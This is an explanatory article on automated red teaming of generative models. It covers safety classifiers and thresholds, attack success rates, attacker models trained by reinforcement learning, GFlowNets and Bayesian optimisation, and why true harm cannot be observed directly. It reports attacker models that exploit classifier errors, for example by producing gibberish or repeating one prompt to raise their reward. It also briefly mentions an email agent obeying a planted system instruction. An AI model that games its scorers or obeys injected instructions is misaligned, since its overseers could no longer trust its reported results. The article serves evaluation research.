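# Surrogate safety classifiers and thresholds in red teaming of generative models

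## Red teaming, safety classifiers and thresholds: the basic terms

Red teaming a generative model means searching for inputs that make it produce unsafe output. A person can do this by typing at a chatbot, or a program can send it half a million questions. That is too many replies for people to read, so the red team uses a classifier, which is software that gives each output a score. A threshold on the score separates failures from the rest. The classifier is a surrogate for the judgement the red team cares about, such as that of a careful expert applying a written policy. Both the list of failures and the failure rate that the red team reports depend on how well the classifier matches that judgement.

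### Outputs as random draws

A generative model takes an input $x$, such as a message or a caption, and produces a new output $y$, such as a reply or a picture. It assigns probabilities to the possible outputs and samples from them, so the same input can produce different outputs. The model under test, called the target model, samples $y$ from a distribution $p(y|x)$.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early text example from the AI developer Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers to try to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. At every turn, the worker saw two replies to the same message and picked the more harmful one. The interface showed two replies partly because each was sampled separately, which gave the worker twice as many chances to find a harmful one.

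*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team tested a text-to-image generator for gender stereotypes. The team used prompts that mentioned people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. A single picture of a female secretary could not have shown this kind of bias, because it lies in the proportions across the 50 images.

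Many harms are simpler because a single output can be unsafe on its own, such as a slur or working instructions for a weapon. Even then, one sampled output is weak evidence about the prompt. If a prompt produces an unsafe reply 2% of the time, a single try will miss it 98% of the time, while fifty independent tries will produce at least one unsafe reply with probability $1 - 0.98^{50}$, about 64%. A formal definition of failure therefore has to specify how likely an unsafe reply must be for the prompt to count as "breaking the model."

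### Red teaming, benchmarks and filters

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, follow earlier historians in tracing red teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religious settings. The name came from the US military, which by the 1960s was running exercises in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Computer security then borrowed the term for exercises in which specialists model an adversary and map a system's weak points. In 2023 a US executive order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues thought this definition strikingly vague. The six AI exercises they examined varied in who did the testing, what access the testers had, which risks they looked for and how much was published afterwards.

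Such exercises all have an attacker, the person or program that proposes inputs to the target. The attacker can be a crowdworker, a weapons expert or another language model. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an automated version, built mostly at the AI laboratory DeepMind. One language model wrote 500,000 questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

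Benchmarking can resemble red teaming, but it tests every model on the same list of inputs, written before testing began. This makes models easy to compare, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note, but it also limits the test to harms that the list's writers already had in mind. A red team can choose each input after seeing how the model responded to the last one, and may find kinds of harm that nobody had listed.

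The two methods can give different results for the same model. Ganguli and colleagues had earlier found in static tests that putting examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before every conversation made a language model safer. When crowdworkers attacked the model, however, the examples did not make it significantly harder to break.

A filter runs inside a deployed product and changes what the user gets. In *Llama Guard* (2023), Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta describe a classifier of the same name that checks both the user's message and the model's reply against written guidelines, so that a product can act on the result in real time. The classifier in *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates, from the first ten steps of generation, how likely the rest of the reply is to be unsafe, so the product can stop there. In a red-teaming exercise, a classifier can simply count the unsafe replies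 it detects, without blocking them.

The same classifier can grade a benchmark, filter a product and score a red team's attacks. This is convenient, but it can make a defence look more effective than it is. Ganguli and colleagues trained a model on their workers' choices between replies and used its harmlessness score to measure how far each attack had succeeded. In one of the defences, the assistant drafted sixteen replies and the interface showed only the two that the same model scored as least harmful. By that score, the assistant with this defence was the hardest to attack at every model size. Some of the gain may well be real, but an assistant that shows only its best-scoring replies will score well whether or not the score measures harm accurately.

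### Scores and thresholds

A safety classifier takes an output, usually together with the input that produced it, and returns a score $c(x,y)$. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the output looks more unsafe. Some classifiers, including the one at Anthropic, give higher scores to outputs that look safer, so their scores have to be flipped. The score from Perez and colleagues' classifier is its estimate of the probability that a reply is offensive. Llama Guard is a language model that outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and its score comes from the probability of that first word.

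The red team uses a threshold, $t$, to turn a score into a verdict. An output with $c(x,y) \ge t$ counts as unsafe and is called a flagged output; anything lower passes. Perez and colleagues set $t$ at 0.5. *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (2024) required a score above 0.9 on a safety classifier, but used a cutoff of 0.5 on a toxicity classifier because it was harder to trigger. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which classifies prompts in Bangla, uses the same classifier with a threshold of 0.43 in its experiments and 0.35 for operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts. These thresholds are all choices, and different ones could have flagged a different set of outputs.

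The verdict can be wrong, so the true criterion needs its own symbol. Let $s(x,y)$ be 1 if the output is unsafe by the standard the red team cares about, and 0 if it is safe. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish this criterion from the "judge", their word for whatever does the grading in practice. They point out that a red team generally has no direct access to $s$, even though its conclusions are supposed to be about $s$.

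### A thousand outputs

Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts and collects one output from each. Suppose also that we know 100 of the outputs are unsafe and 900 are safe, though in practice this is hardly ever known. The classifier flags 90 of the unsafe outputs and 45 of the safe ones. Comparing the classifier's verdict on each output with the truth gives four possible outcomes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
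|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Truly safe | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of truly unsafe outputs that the classifier flags (90 out of 100, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of truly safe outputs that it flags (45 out of 900, or 5%). Researchers sometimes choose the cutoff to get a particular false-positive rate. For example, *DecipherGuard* (2025) sets the cutoff for one of the filters it compares so that the filter flags only about 1% of safe prompts.

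Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly unsafe. In the example, 90 of the 135 flagged outputs are unsafe, so precision is two thirds.

People easily confuse precision with the false-positive rate. In the original example, the false-positive rate is only 5%, but one flag in three is wrong because safe outputs outnumber unsafe ones nine to one. Precision falls further when unsafe outputs are rarer, even if the classifier is just as good. If only 20 of the 1,000 outputs were unsafe and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 18 unsafe outputs and 49 safe ones, and precision would drop to 27%. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. The classifier in the original example gets 945 of 1,000 verdicts right, but one that never flagged anything would still get 900 right.

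The figure that red teams most often publish is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the classifier counts as successful. In the example it is 135 out of 1,000, or 13.5%, against a true rate of 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation. With $\alpha$ for the true rate, and TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates, the attack success rate to expect is

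$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha) = 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.135.$$

The ten missed failures lower the count and the 45 false flags raise it, so the total is 35 too high. If there were as many missed failures as false flags, the errors would cancel, and the red team would report the right rate even though some of the outputs it counted as failures were not.

"Attack success rate" has a second meaning, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often leave it unclear how they computed theirs. Some researchers count attempts. Others count harmful requests, and may score a request as a success if any of several attempts at it worked. If the 1,000 outputs came from 100 requests with ten attempts each, the 135 flagged outputs could come from as few as 14 requests or from all 100. The same verdicts could therefore give a rate by request anywhere from 14%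 to 100%. Studies also use different tests for whether an output is a success. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 129 papers, mentions some that look for stock refusal phrases such as "I am sorry" and others that ask a language model to decide.

The classifier in Perez and colleagues' experiment flagged 18,444 replies. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 3.7% would have flagged about as many from a chatbot that never offended anyone, so the count alone doesn't show that any of the replies were offensive. Some were, since the replies that Perez and colleagues print include plenty of insults and threats. But their classifier had at least one systematic fault, which was that it flagged far too many of the attacker's questions. In the conversations used to train it, people trying to provoke a chatbot always spoke first, and the classifier had learned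 to treat a line's position as a sign of offence. Putting "Hello" in front of each question, so that the question no longer came first, cut the share of flagged questions by a factor of 3.5. When a classifier produces many false positives, Perez and colleagues advise treating its flags only as candidates for people or other classifiers to check.

In the thousand-output example, the red team wants to find the 100 unsafe outputs. The classifier flags 135 outputs, but 45 of them are safe, and another ten unsafe outputs are among the 865 unflagged ones that nobody has a reason to open. The table can show these errors only because the example supplied the true labels. A real red team sees only the totals in the bottom row, and has to do further work to learn which of the 135 are real failures and where the missing ten are.

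## The search for unsafe outputs

A program that makes small talk with a chatbot will find different failures from a person who spends a week rewording one request, even if the same classifier scores the outputs of both. A red team needs a definition of a failing input to compare such searches.

### Three sets of inputs

Because outputs are random, the definition needs a minimum probability of unsafe output, $r$, at which an input counts as a failure. The true failure set contains every input that reaches this minimum by the true criterion:

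$$F_r = \{x : \Pr_{y \sim p(y|x)}[s(x,y)=1] \ge r\}.$$

The flagged failure set puts the classifier's score and threshold in place of $s$:

$$\hat F_{r,t} = \{x : \Pr_{y \sim p(y|x)}[c(x,y)\ge t] \ge r\}.$$

Both sets exist whether or not anyone searches. The found set is the finite list of flagged inputs that one run of a search returns, and another run with different random draws will usually return a different list.

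The classifier in the thousand-output example flags 90% of unsafe outputs and 5% of safe ones. Suppose those rates hold for every input. A prompt that produces unsafe output 2% of the time will produce flagged output $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98 = 6.7\%$ of the time, and a harmless prompt will do so 5% of the time. If the red team sets $r$ at 5%, the flagged failure set contains every possible input, even harmless ones. If it sets $r$ at 95%, the set is empty, because even a prompt that always produces unsafe output is flagged only 90% of the time. Real classifiers make more mistakes on some inputs than on others, so the mismatch varies between inputs. Still, a red team can't choose a sensible $r$ without knowing something about its classifier's errors.

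The found set can include inputs outside the flagged failure set. Many searches sample only one output per input, so a prompt with a 2% chance of flagged output can be included by luck, and one with a 90% chance can be missed. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does not use $r$ in its definition. It treats the target as a function with one output per input and calls an input positive if that output scores above 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. This definition works for a target that always gives the same reply to an input, but if the target samples its outputs, the label describes only a single draw.

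### How often must an input fail?

The choice of $r$ can greatly change the result. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five chat models, without the trick wordings known as jailbreaks. A model judge gave each reply one of five scores from 0 to 1, and the team counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply per request, always choosing the most probable next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When the team sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one. A user who asks Llama once faces roughly the lower rate, but a user who runs a script to repeat each request thousands of times faces the higher one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

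Measuring such small probabilities also requires a very accurate judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, a request that never got an unsafe reply would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 samples. The Olmo result suggests that the judge did better than this. If its mistakes were spread evenly across requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one safe Olmo reply in 50,000, because a higher rate would have produced flags on more than 17.9% of the requests. The Llama result is less reassuring, since an error rate of one in 7,400 could account for the whole 74%.

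Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate these probabilities with fewer samples. They made an unsafe version of each target by adding a vector to its internal activations, and sampled replies from that version. They then weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the real target divided by its probability under the unsafe version. A harmful reply that is 100 times more likely under the unsafe version therefore counts as a hundredth of a failure. With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed closely with those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

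Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They define "behavior frequency" as the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which plays the same role as $r$. They also define an aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of $n$ queries produces the behaviour when each gets one reply:

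$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Suppose a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing weapon instructions. With $r$ at 1%, none of them counts as a failure and the behaviour frequency is zero, but the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query produces the instructions, is 63%. A developer who only looks for prompts that fail routinely would miss this risk.

Jones and colleagues also needed a surrogate for the behaviour. In their tests of dangerous chemical and biological advice, they mostly used the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a telling keyword within it. Both probabilities are quick to compute, but a model can word harmful advice in many other ways.

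### Four goals for a search

A single confirmed failure disproves the claim that a target never does something, and one may be all an outside attacker needs. A search that finds no failures proves much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low, because bugs often escape testers, especially those with limited access or resources.

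A developer who wants to train the target model to refuse needs many examples of its failures, so the goal is to find as many as possible within a query budget.

Red teams often look for varied failures, because a thousand rewordings of one request are of limited use. Lee, Lee and colleagues define the task as finding as many positive inputs as possible with at most $N_Q$ queries, while keeping Self-BLEU below a ceiling. Self-BLEU compares each text in a set with the others and rises as they share more word sequences.

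The fourth goal is the highest expected score, which suits an attacker that is itself a model in training. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the attacker proposes input $x$, training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi,\; y \sim p(y|x)}[c(x,y)].$$

This expression does not reward variety. An attacker that repeats one prompt with an average score of 0.95 scores higher than an attacker that uses a thousand different prompts with an average score of 0.90.

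The expected score doesn't depend on the threshold $t$. Suppose one prompt's outputs always score 0.6, while another's score 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The first prompt has the higher expected score, 0.6 against 0.5. But if $t$ is 0.7, the first never produces a flagged output, while the second does half the time.

### The experiment by Perez and colleagues

Perez and colleagues set the pattern for automated red teaming with an experiment that compared several kinds of search on one target. The target was Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), prompted to act as a chatbot. The attacker was the same model with a different prompt. The team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher as the classifier, using a dataset of labelled conversations. The classifier's verdicts matched the labels 84.5% of the time.

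The search began with random sampling, which produced the 500,000 questions described earlier. The attacker received the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and continued the list. Each question got one answer, so the flagged share of 3.7% is an average over questions. It would be the same if 3.7% of the questions always got a flagged answer or if every question got one 3.7% of the time.

For the next method, the team put five of the earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples. They picked each question with probability proportional to $e^{c/T}$, where $c$ was its answer's score. They set $T$ to 0.1, so a question whose answer scored 1 was about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose answer scored 0. The attacker continued the list with similar questions, and the share of flagged answers rose to 7.7%.

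In supervised fine-tuning, the team trained the attacker on the questions that had produced flagged answers, to make it more likely to write similar ones. The method gives these questions equal weight, whether their answers scored 0.51 or 0.99. After this training, 8.7% of the attacker's questions produced flagged answers.

Reinforcement learning instead trained the attacker on new questions it wrote itself. The chatbot answered each question, and the attacker received a reward of $-\log(1-c)$, where $c$ is the classifier's score for the answer. Training then made questions with high rewards more likely. The reward is about 0.7 for a score of 0.5, 2.3 for 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99, so the attacker gained by pushing scores far beyond the 0.5 at which the classifier flagged an answer. To keep the attacker from repeating one successful question, Perez and colleagues penalized it for moving away from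 its starting model, and they tried three weights for this penalty.

| Source of the questions | Flagged answers | Self-BLEU (higher means more alike) | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Resampling from hits | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
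| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

With the weakest penalty, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", and most were some version of asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The objective rewarded the attacker for finding a question with a high expected score and repeating it. The team had 2,598 questions written by people and compared batches of the same size from each method. At the rates in the table, a batch that size gives about 1,100 flagged answers with this attacker and 96 with random sampling, but a large share of the 1,100 come from variations on one question.

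A higher rate doesn't always reduce variety this much. Perez and colleagues also tried a smaller attacker, with 7 billion parameters, and lowered $T$ so that its examples came increasingly from the highest-scoring questions. The share of flagged answers rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU stayed near 33. However, the share of questions that the classifier rated offensive also rose, from 7% to 36%.

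The team then used the same chatbot and the same 500,000 random questions to look for a different harm. They checked whether each answer contained 13 consecutive words from the chatbot's training data, and found 1,709 that did. This new classifier flagged a different set of failures.

They also sampled 100,000 questions about phone numbers and used a text pattern to detect numbers in the answers, which matched 3,206 answers. Some of these gave a real helpline in a suitable context, while others presented a stranger's number as the chatbot's own. The pattern matches both, so someone has to read the answers to find the harmful ones.

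### Sampling in proportion to reward

In theory, a penalty like the one in Perez and colleagues' experiment should be enough to preserve variety. According to *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025), the best possible attacker under such a penalty spreads its probability over many prompts, with more on those that score well. Training often stops well short of this, because an attacker that has found an easy prompt with a high reward has little incentive to explore others.

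A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, has a different training objective. It should propose each input with probability proportional to its reward:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} R(x').$$

If only three prompts exist, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, an attacker that maximises reward uses the best one every time. A GFlowNet uses them 50%, 45% and 5% of the time.

*Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied this to language models. The reward combined the classifier's log score, averaged over several sampled replies, with a measure of how natural the prompt looked. Averaging makes the reward depend more on the prompt itself and less on one lucky reply.

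Researchers trained attackers against a small chat model, Gemma-2b-it, and counted a prompt as a success if a safety classifier scored the model's reply above 0.5. An attacker trained with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, succeeded with 98% of its prompts, but the prompts were almost identical. They worked on one of ten other models and failed completely on the other nine. An attacker trained with a GFlowNet alone succeeded only 12% of the time on Gemma, but during training it had found many high-scoring prompts, which the researchers used to retrain the original attacker. The retrained attacker succeeded 85% of the time on Gemma and between 23% and 77% of the time on the ten other models. Its prompts are more useful than REINFORCE's to a red team that wants to train or test other models, despite their lower success rate on Gemma.

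### Predicting scores before asking

A red team that pays for every query can use Bayesian optimisation to guess which inputs are worth sending, based on a statistical model of the inputs already tried. Lee, Lee and colleagues started from pools of up to a million candidate inputs, sent a random selection to the target, and fitted a Gaussian process to the resulting scores. This model predicts a score for each untried input, with a measure of uncertainty, based on how similar the input is to those already tried.

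The next input is the one with the largest expected improvement,

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\max(f(x) - f^+, 0)],$$

where $f(x)$ is the unknown score and $f^+$ is the level to beat, typically the best score so far. An input can rank highly because the model predicts a high score or because the model is very unsure about it. The team also subtracted a penalty for similarity to the positive inputs they already had. After each batch of queries they refitted the model and chose again. In one test on the chatbot BlenderBot-3B, with a limit of 20,000 queries, a version that also edited words in the candidates found more than three times as many positive inputs as the methods they compared it with.

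Papers on Bayesian optimisation call the Gaussian process a "surrogate model", which is easy to confuse with a surrogate classifier. The Gaussian process predicts a score before the target has seen the input, while the classifier produces that score from an actual output, in place of the true criterion. If the Gaussian process predicts 0.9 and the reply scores 0.1, the red team has wasted one query, but the next fit will be better. More queries won't reveal that the classifier has given 0.9 to a harmless reply, because the same classifier grades every reply and the Gaussian process will learn to predict its mistake.

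### Where the classifier acts

A classifier can enter a search in four places, and its errors have different effects in each.

When the classifier's score is used as a reward, it shapes what the attacker learns to write. The reward is usually the raw score, so small differences matter even between scores far from the threshold.

A classifier can also be used to choose among existing samples. Perez and colleagues used classifier scores to select examples for the attacker's prompt and questions for supervised fine-tuning. Lee, Kim and colleagues retrained their GFlowNet attacker on prompts that met a score cutoff. A false positive at this stage becomes an example for generating further prompts.

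A search for one failure may also end at the classifier's first flag, which is risky if failures are rare. Suppose 1% of a search's outputs are unsafe and the classifier has the error rates from the thousand-output example. It will flag 5.85% of outputs, so the search will stop after about 17 attempts on average. In 85% of such searches, the final output will be safe. A person can prevent this with little effort by checking each flag and restarting the search after a false one.

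Finally, the classifier can be used to calculate the attack success rate. Perez and colleagues used one classifier to choose examples, reward the attacker and count its successes. For each target, Lee, Kim and colleagues also used the same classifier to reward the attacker and count its successes. The reported rate then measures how well the attacker has learned to raise that classifier's score, which it can also do by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. Lee, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their toxicity score is only a proxy for an output's true harm, which depends on social context.

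### Newer objectives and the same kind of reward

Chouldechova and colleagues note that generative models now routinely write the attacks and grade the results. Much of the work since Perez and colleagues' experiment has aimed to make attacks more varied. Researchers have changed the attacker's objective, its target and how it learns, but they still use an automatic score of the output to decide whether an attack has worked.

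*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used a language model to produce many separate attack goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for a model judge, such as whether a reply explains in detail how to embezzle money. The judge's probability of "yes" became the reward. For unsafe content, the reward was the average of that probability and the score from a general moderation classifier, so a reply that scores 1 on its goal and 0 on moderation gets the same reward as one that scores 0.5 on both. The attacker also made several attempts in a row and got a higher reward when a new attack differed in style or tactics from its earlier ones. This method changed the surrogate more than most later work did, since each goal had its own grading question.

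Yun and colleagues periodically trained the target model to refuse the prompts that had already worked, so those prompts stopped earning rewards and the attacker had to find others. They reset the attacker each time but kept the same classifier, Llama Guard 2, with a cutoff of 0.5. To compare this method with an ordinary GFlowNet, they trained one model to refuse each method's prompts and attacked it with the other method's. The new method's prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against the model trained on the GFlowNet's prompts, while the GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the model trained on the new method's. Training the target also changes $p(y|x)$, and with it the failure set. A prompt from a late round has succeeded against a retrained target, so the red team should check that it works on the original too.

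Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, dealt with a weakness in the GFlowNet objective itself. The constant $Z$ is a sum over every possible prompt, so nobody can compute it, and poor estimates make training unstable. They trained the attacker on pairs of prompts instead, with the loss

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2.$$

Kwon and colleagues divided one prompt's probability by another's, which cancels the normalizing constant $Z$. Their attacker had a 92% success rate and produced 134 unique attacks, compared with 17 from the ordinary GFlowNet. But the toxicity classifier could give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3, and attackers had learned to produce gibberish for that reward. Kwon and colleagues kept the classifier but gave zero reward to any prompt whose least likely words were too improbable.

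OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) adds the requirement that attacks be valid as well as diverse, because a real attacker can't control every part of the target's surroundings. For example, an agent that reads email might obey a planted system instruction, but that matters little if no outsider could plant one.

Some recent attackers still have no incentive to vary their prompts. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the reward is only the yes-or-no label of a classifier from HarmBench, a standard test set for attacks, so the attacker gains nothing from a second prompt that works as well as the first. The advantage of this reward over a raw score is that, if it is 1 for a flagged output and 0 otherwise, a prompt's expected reward is exactly its probability of producing flagged output. This is the probability compared with $r$ to define the flagged failure set.

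*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several methods that reward variety directly. One of them, Rainbow Teaming, sorts attacks into a grid of topics and styles and tries to fill each cell with a successful one. But a program has to measure variety too, and an attacker can learn to score well on that measure without producing usefully different attacks. *AutoPI* (2026), which covers attacks on AI agents, reports that the developers of one attacker, RL-Hammer, found that attackers tended to do this.

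## Why the true safety criterion cannot be observed

The automated searches described so far all reward or select inputs by an automatic score. If they could use the true criterion $s$ instead, the classifier's mistakes wouldn't matter. The case for saying that they can't has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A claim about a model's safety is a claim about $s$, whichever classifier the red team used.
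2. The red team cannot look up $s$ for each output while the search is running.
3. So the search optimises, and the red team reports, something other than $s$.

Safety claims are about $s$, but this is easy to forget because papers often use the word "unsafe" for a classifier's verdict. In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, for example, a reply is unsafe if it scores high enough on a classifier trained on crowdworkers' ratings. This rule is clear, but few readers care about the score itself, and they want to know whether the model produces things that could hurt someone.

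Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which one attack has a success rate of 65% and another has 40%. These rates show that the classifier flagged a larger share of the first attack's outputs. The claim that the first attack is more effective also depends on whether the flagged outputs are really unsafe. A red team could report only what the classifier flagged, but nobody could use that alone to decide whether to release a model. The rate also depends partly on the scoring rule. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter classifier that also flags borderline replies will give a higher rate of harm for the same model.

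The classifier might still agree with $s$ on every output the search produces, but the red team could only find that out by consulting $s$.

### From a concept to a measurement

Social scientists have long had to measure things that they can't observe directly, such as how democratic a country is. Chouldechova and colleagues borrow a four-level framework for this kind of measurement that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier set out in 2001. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word like "toxic". The systematised concept is one explicit definition chosen from those meanings. The instrument is whatever applies the definition to particular cases, and the measurements are the results.

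For example, the operator of a British search chatbot might start with a general idea of toxic speech, define it as a list of ways in which language can promote violence, then train a language model to recognise them and count how many appear in each conversation. In red teaming, the background concept is safety, and $s$ corresponds to the definition. The classifier and its threshold are the instrument, and the attack success rate summarises the measurements.

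Mistakes can occur between any two levels. Chouldechova and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a definition that counts an output as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A program could apply this definition perfectly, and the results would still have nothing to do with safety. They call this kind of mismatch a conceptual gap. Measurement error occurs at a lower level, when the definition is sensible but the instrument applies it incorrectly.

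They call $s$ an "oracle", a function that would give the right verdict on any output if anyone could query it. If a company's policy defines the harm, $s$ is an expert's ruling on whether the output violates the policy. They also specify which harmful requests the attacker might make and what resources the attacker has, in order to define what an attack success rate is supposed to estimate.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in *N-GLARE*. An evaluator's verdict on an output approximates a safety function, with values 0 and 1, that the evaluator cannot access. They propose a measure that uses the target model's internal activations instead of its output. Since they couldn't compare this measure with the safety function either, they checked whether it ranked more than 40 models in the same order as ordinary red teaming. It largely did, using less than 1% of the resources.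 The measure is useful if ordinary red teaming ranks the models correctly, but otherwise it reproduces the same errors.

### Criteria that nobody wrote down

Sometimes a red team can't observe $s$ because nobody has decided what it is. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies of jailbreaks seldom state what counts as success. Most treat any reply that complies with a harmful request as a safety failure, but they often leave "complies" undefined.

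Suppose an attacker asks for help making a phishing website, and the model describes in general terms what such sites look like but provides no code. One reader might count this as compliance because the model didn't refuse. Another might say that the attacker got nothing usable. More time or expertise wouldn't help them agree, because they are applying different criteria.

A classifier will still give this reply a score, and the red team can compare its scores with human labels and report an accuracy. But if each labeller used their own idea of compliance, this accuracy doesn't measure how well the classifier applies any one criterion.

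### Criteria that people dispute

People may apply the same written criterion differently. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) asked 225 people to attack a chatbot at Google DeepMind, each time trying to make it break a particular rule of a written content policy. At least two other people then rated each dialogue on a four-point scale, from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and explained their ratings.

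The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 when the team reduced the ratings to yes or no. The raters' explanations show that many disagreements were about what the rules meant. For example, raters disagreed about whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rule against them. Some raters also excused the chatbot when the attacker had tricked it.

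Judgments also depended on the rater. When an attack targeted a demographic group, raters from that group said the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. For the rule on stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 17% of the dialogues had raters from both sets, so the comparison is mostly between different dialogues. Even so, it suggests that a flagged output could be a true positive by one group's standards and a false positive by another's.

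When two ratings of a dialogue were at least two steps apart, the team gave both explanations to a third person, who weighed them and added another rating. A different arbitrator might have rated the dialogue differently, and the team kept all three ratings instead of treating the last as the truth.

### Harm that happens outside the text

For some harms, experts could only predict whether a reply would contribute to the harm, even if they all agreed. Whether a reply helps someone make a biological weapon depends on whether its instructions work and on what the reader is able to do. The same reply might not help a beginner, who couldn't carry out the instructions, or a virologist, who wouldn't need them.

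Researchers can measure such consequences, but only with an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The trial tested whether language models help novices with the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 77 participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

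The participants worked alone on five tasks, which ranged from basic pipetting to producing a type of virus not known to cause disease. The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the two groups' samples together so that the staff assessing them couldn't tell who had used a model.

Four people in the language model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit. People with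 models also got further through most of the intermediate steps, so the main result does not show that the models were no help.

The trial took roughly 22,000 hours of participants' time. People with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or something like 65,000 in total. The trial still doesn't give a value of $s$ for any single reply, because it compares two groups of people and doesn't show which replies made a difference.

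Hong and colleagues also had to choose thresholds for success. After the sessions ended, but before they knew who was in which group, they cut the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original figure because of practical limits on the materials. The trial is itself a stand-in for actual harm, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and nobody could ethically have asked them to make a dangerous virus. It also tested models from mid-2025, which their developers have since replaced.

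Cheaper experiments measure outcomes further removed from actual harm. In the study reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices answered test questions and did coding tasks on computers. The study can show whether a model helps a novice answer a virology question, but not whether the novice could keep cells alive in a lab.

Medical researchers make a similar choice when they use a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test result, in place of survival. Kaur notes that this is justified only if the surrogate predicts the real outcome in the patients concerned. Language models had outscored experts on biology tests before the laboratory trial, but those scores poorly predicted what novices would achieve using the models. A classifier that checks replies for correct technical detail could mislead for the same reason.

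### Judgement that costs too much

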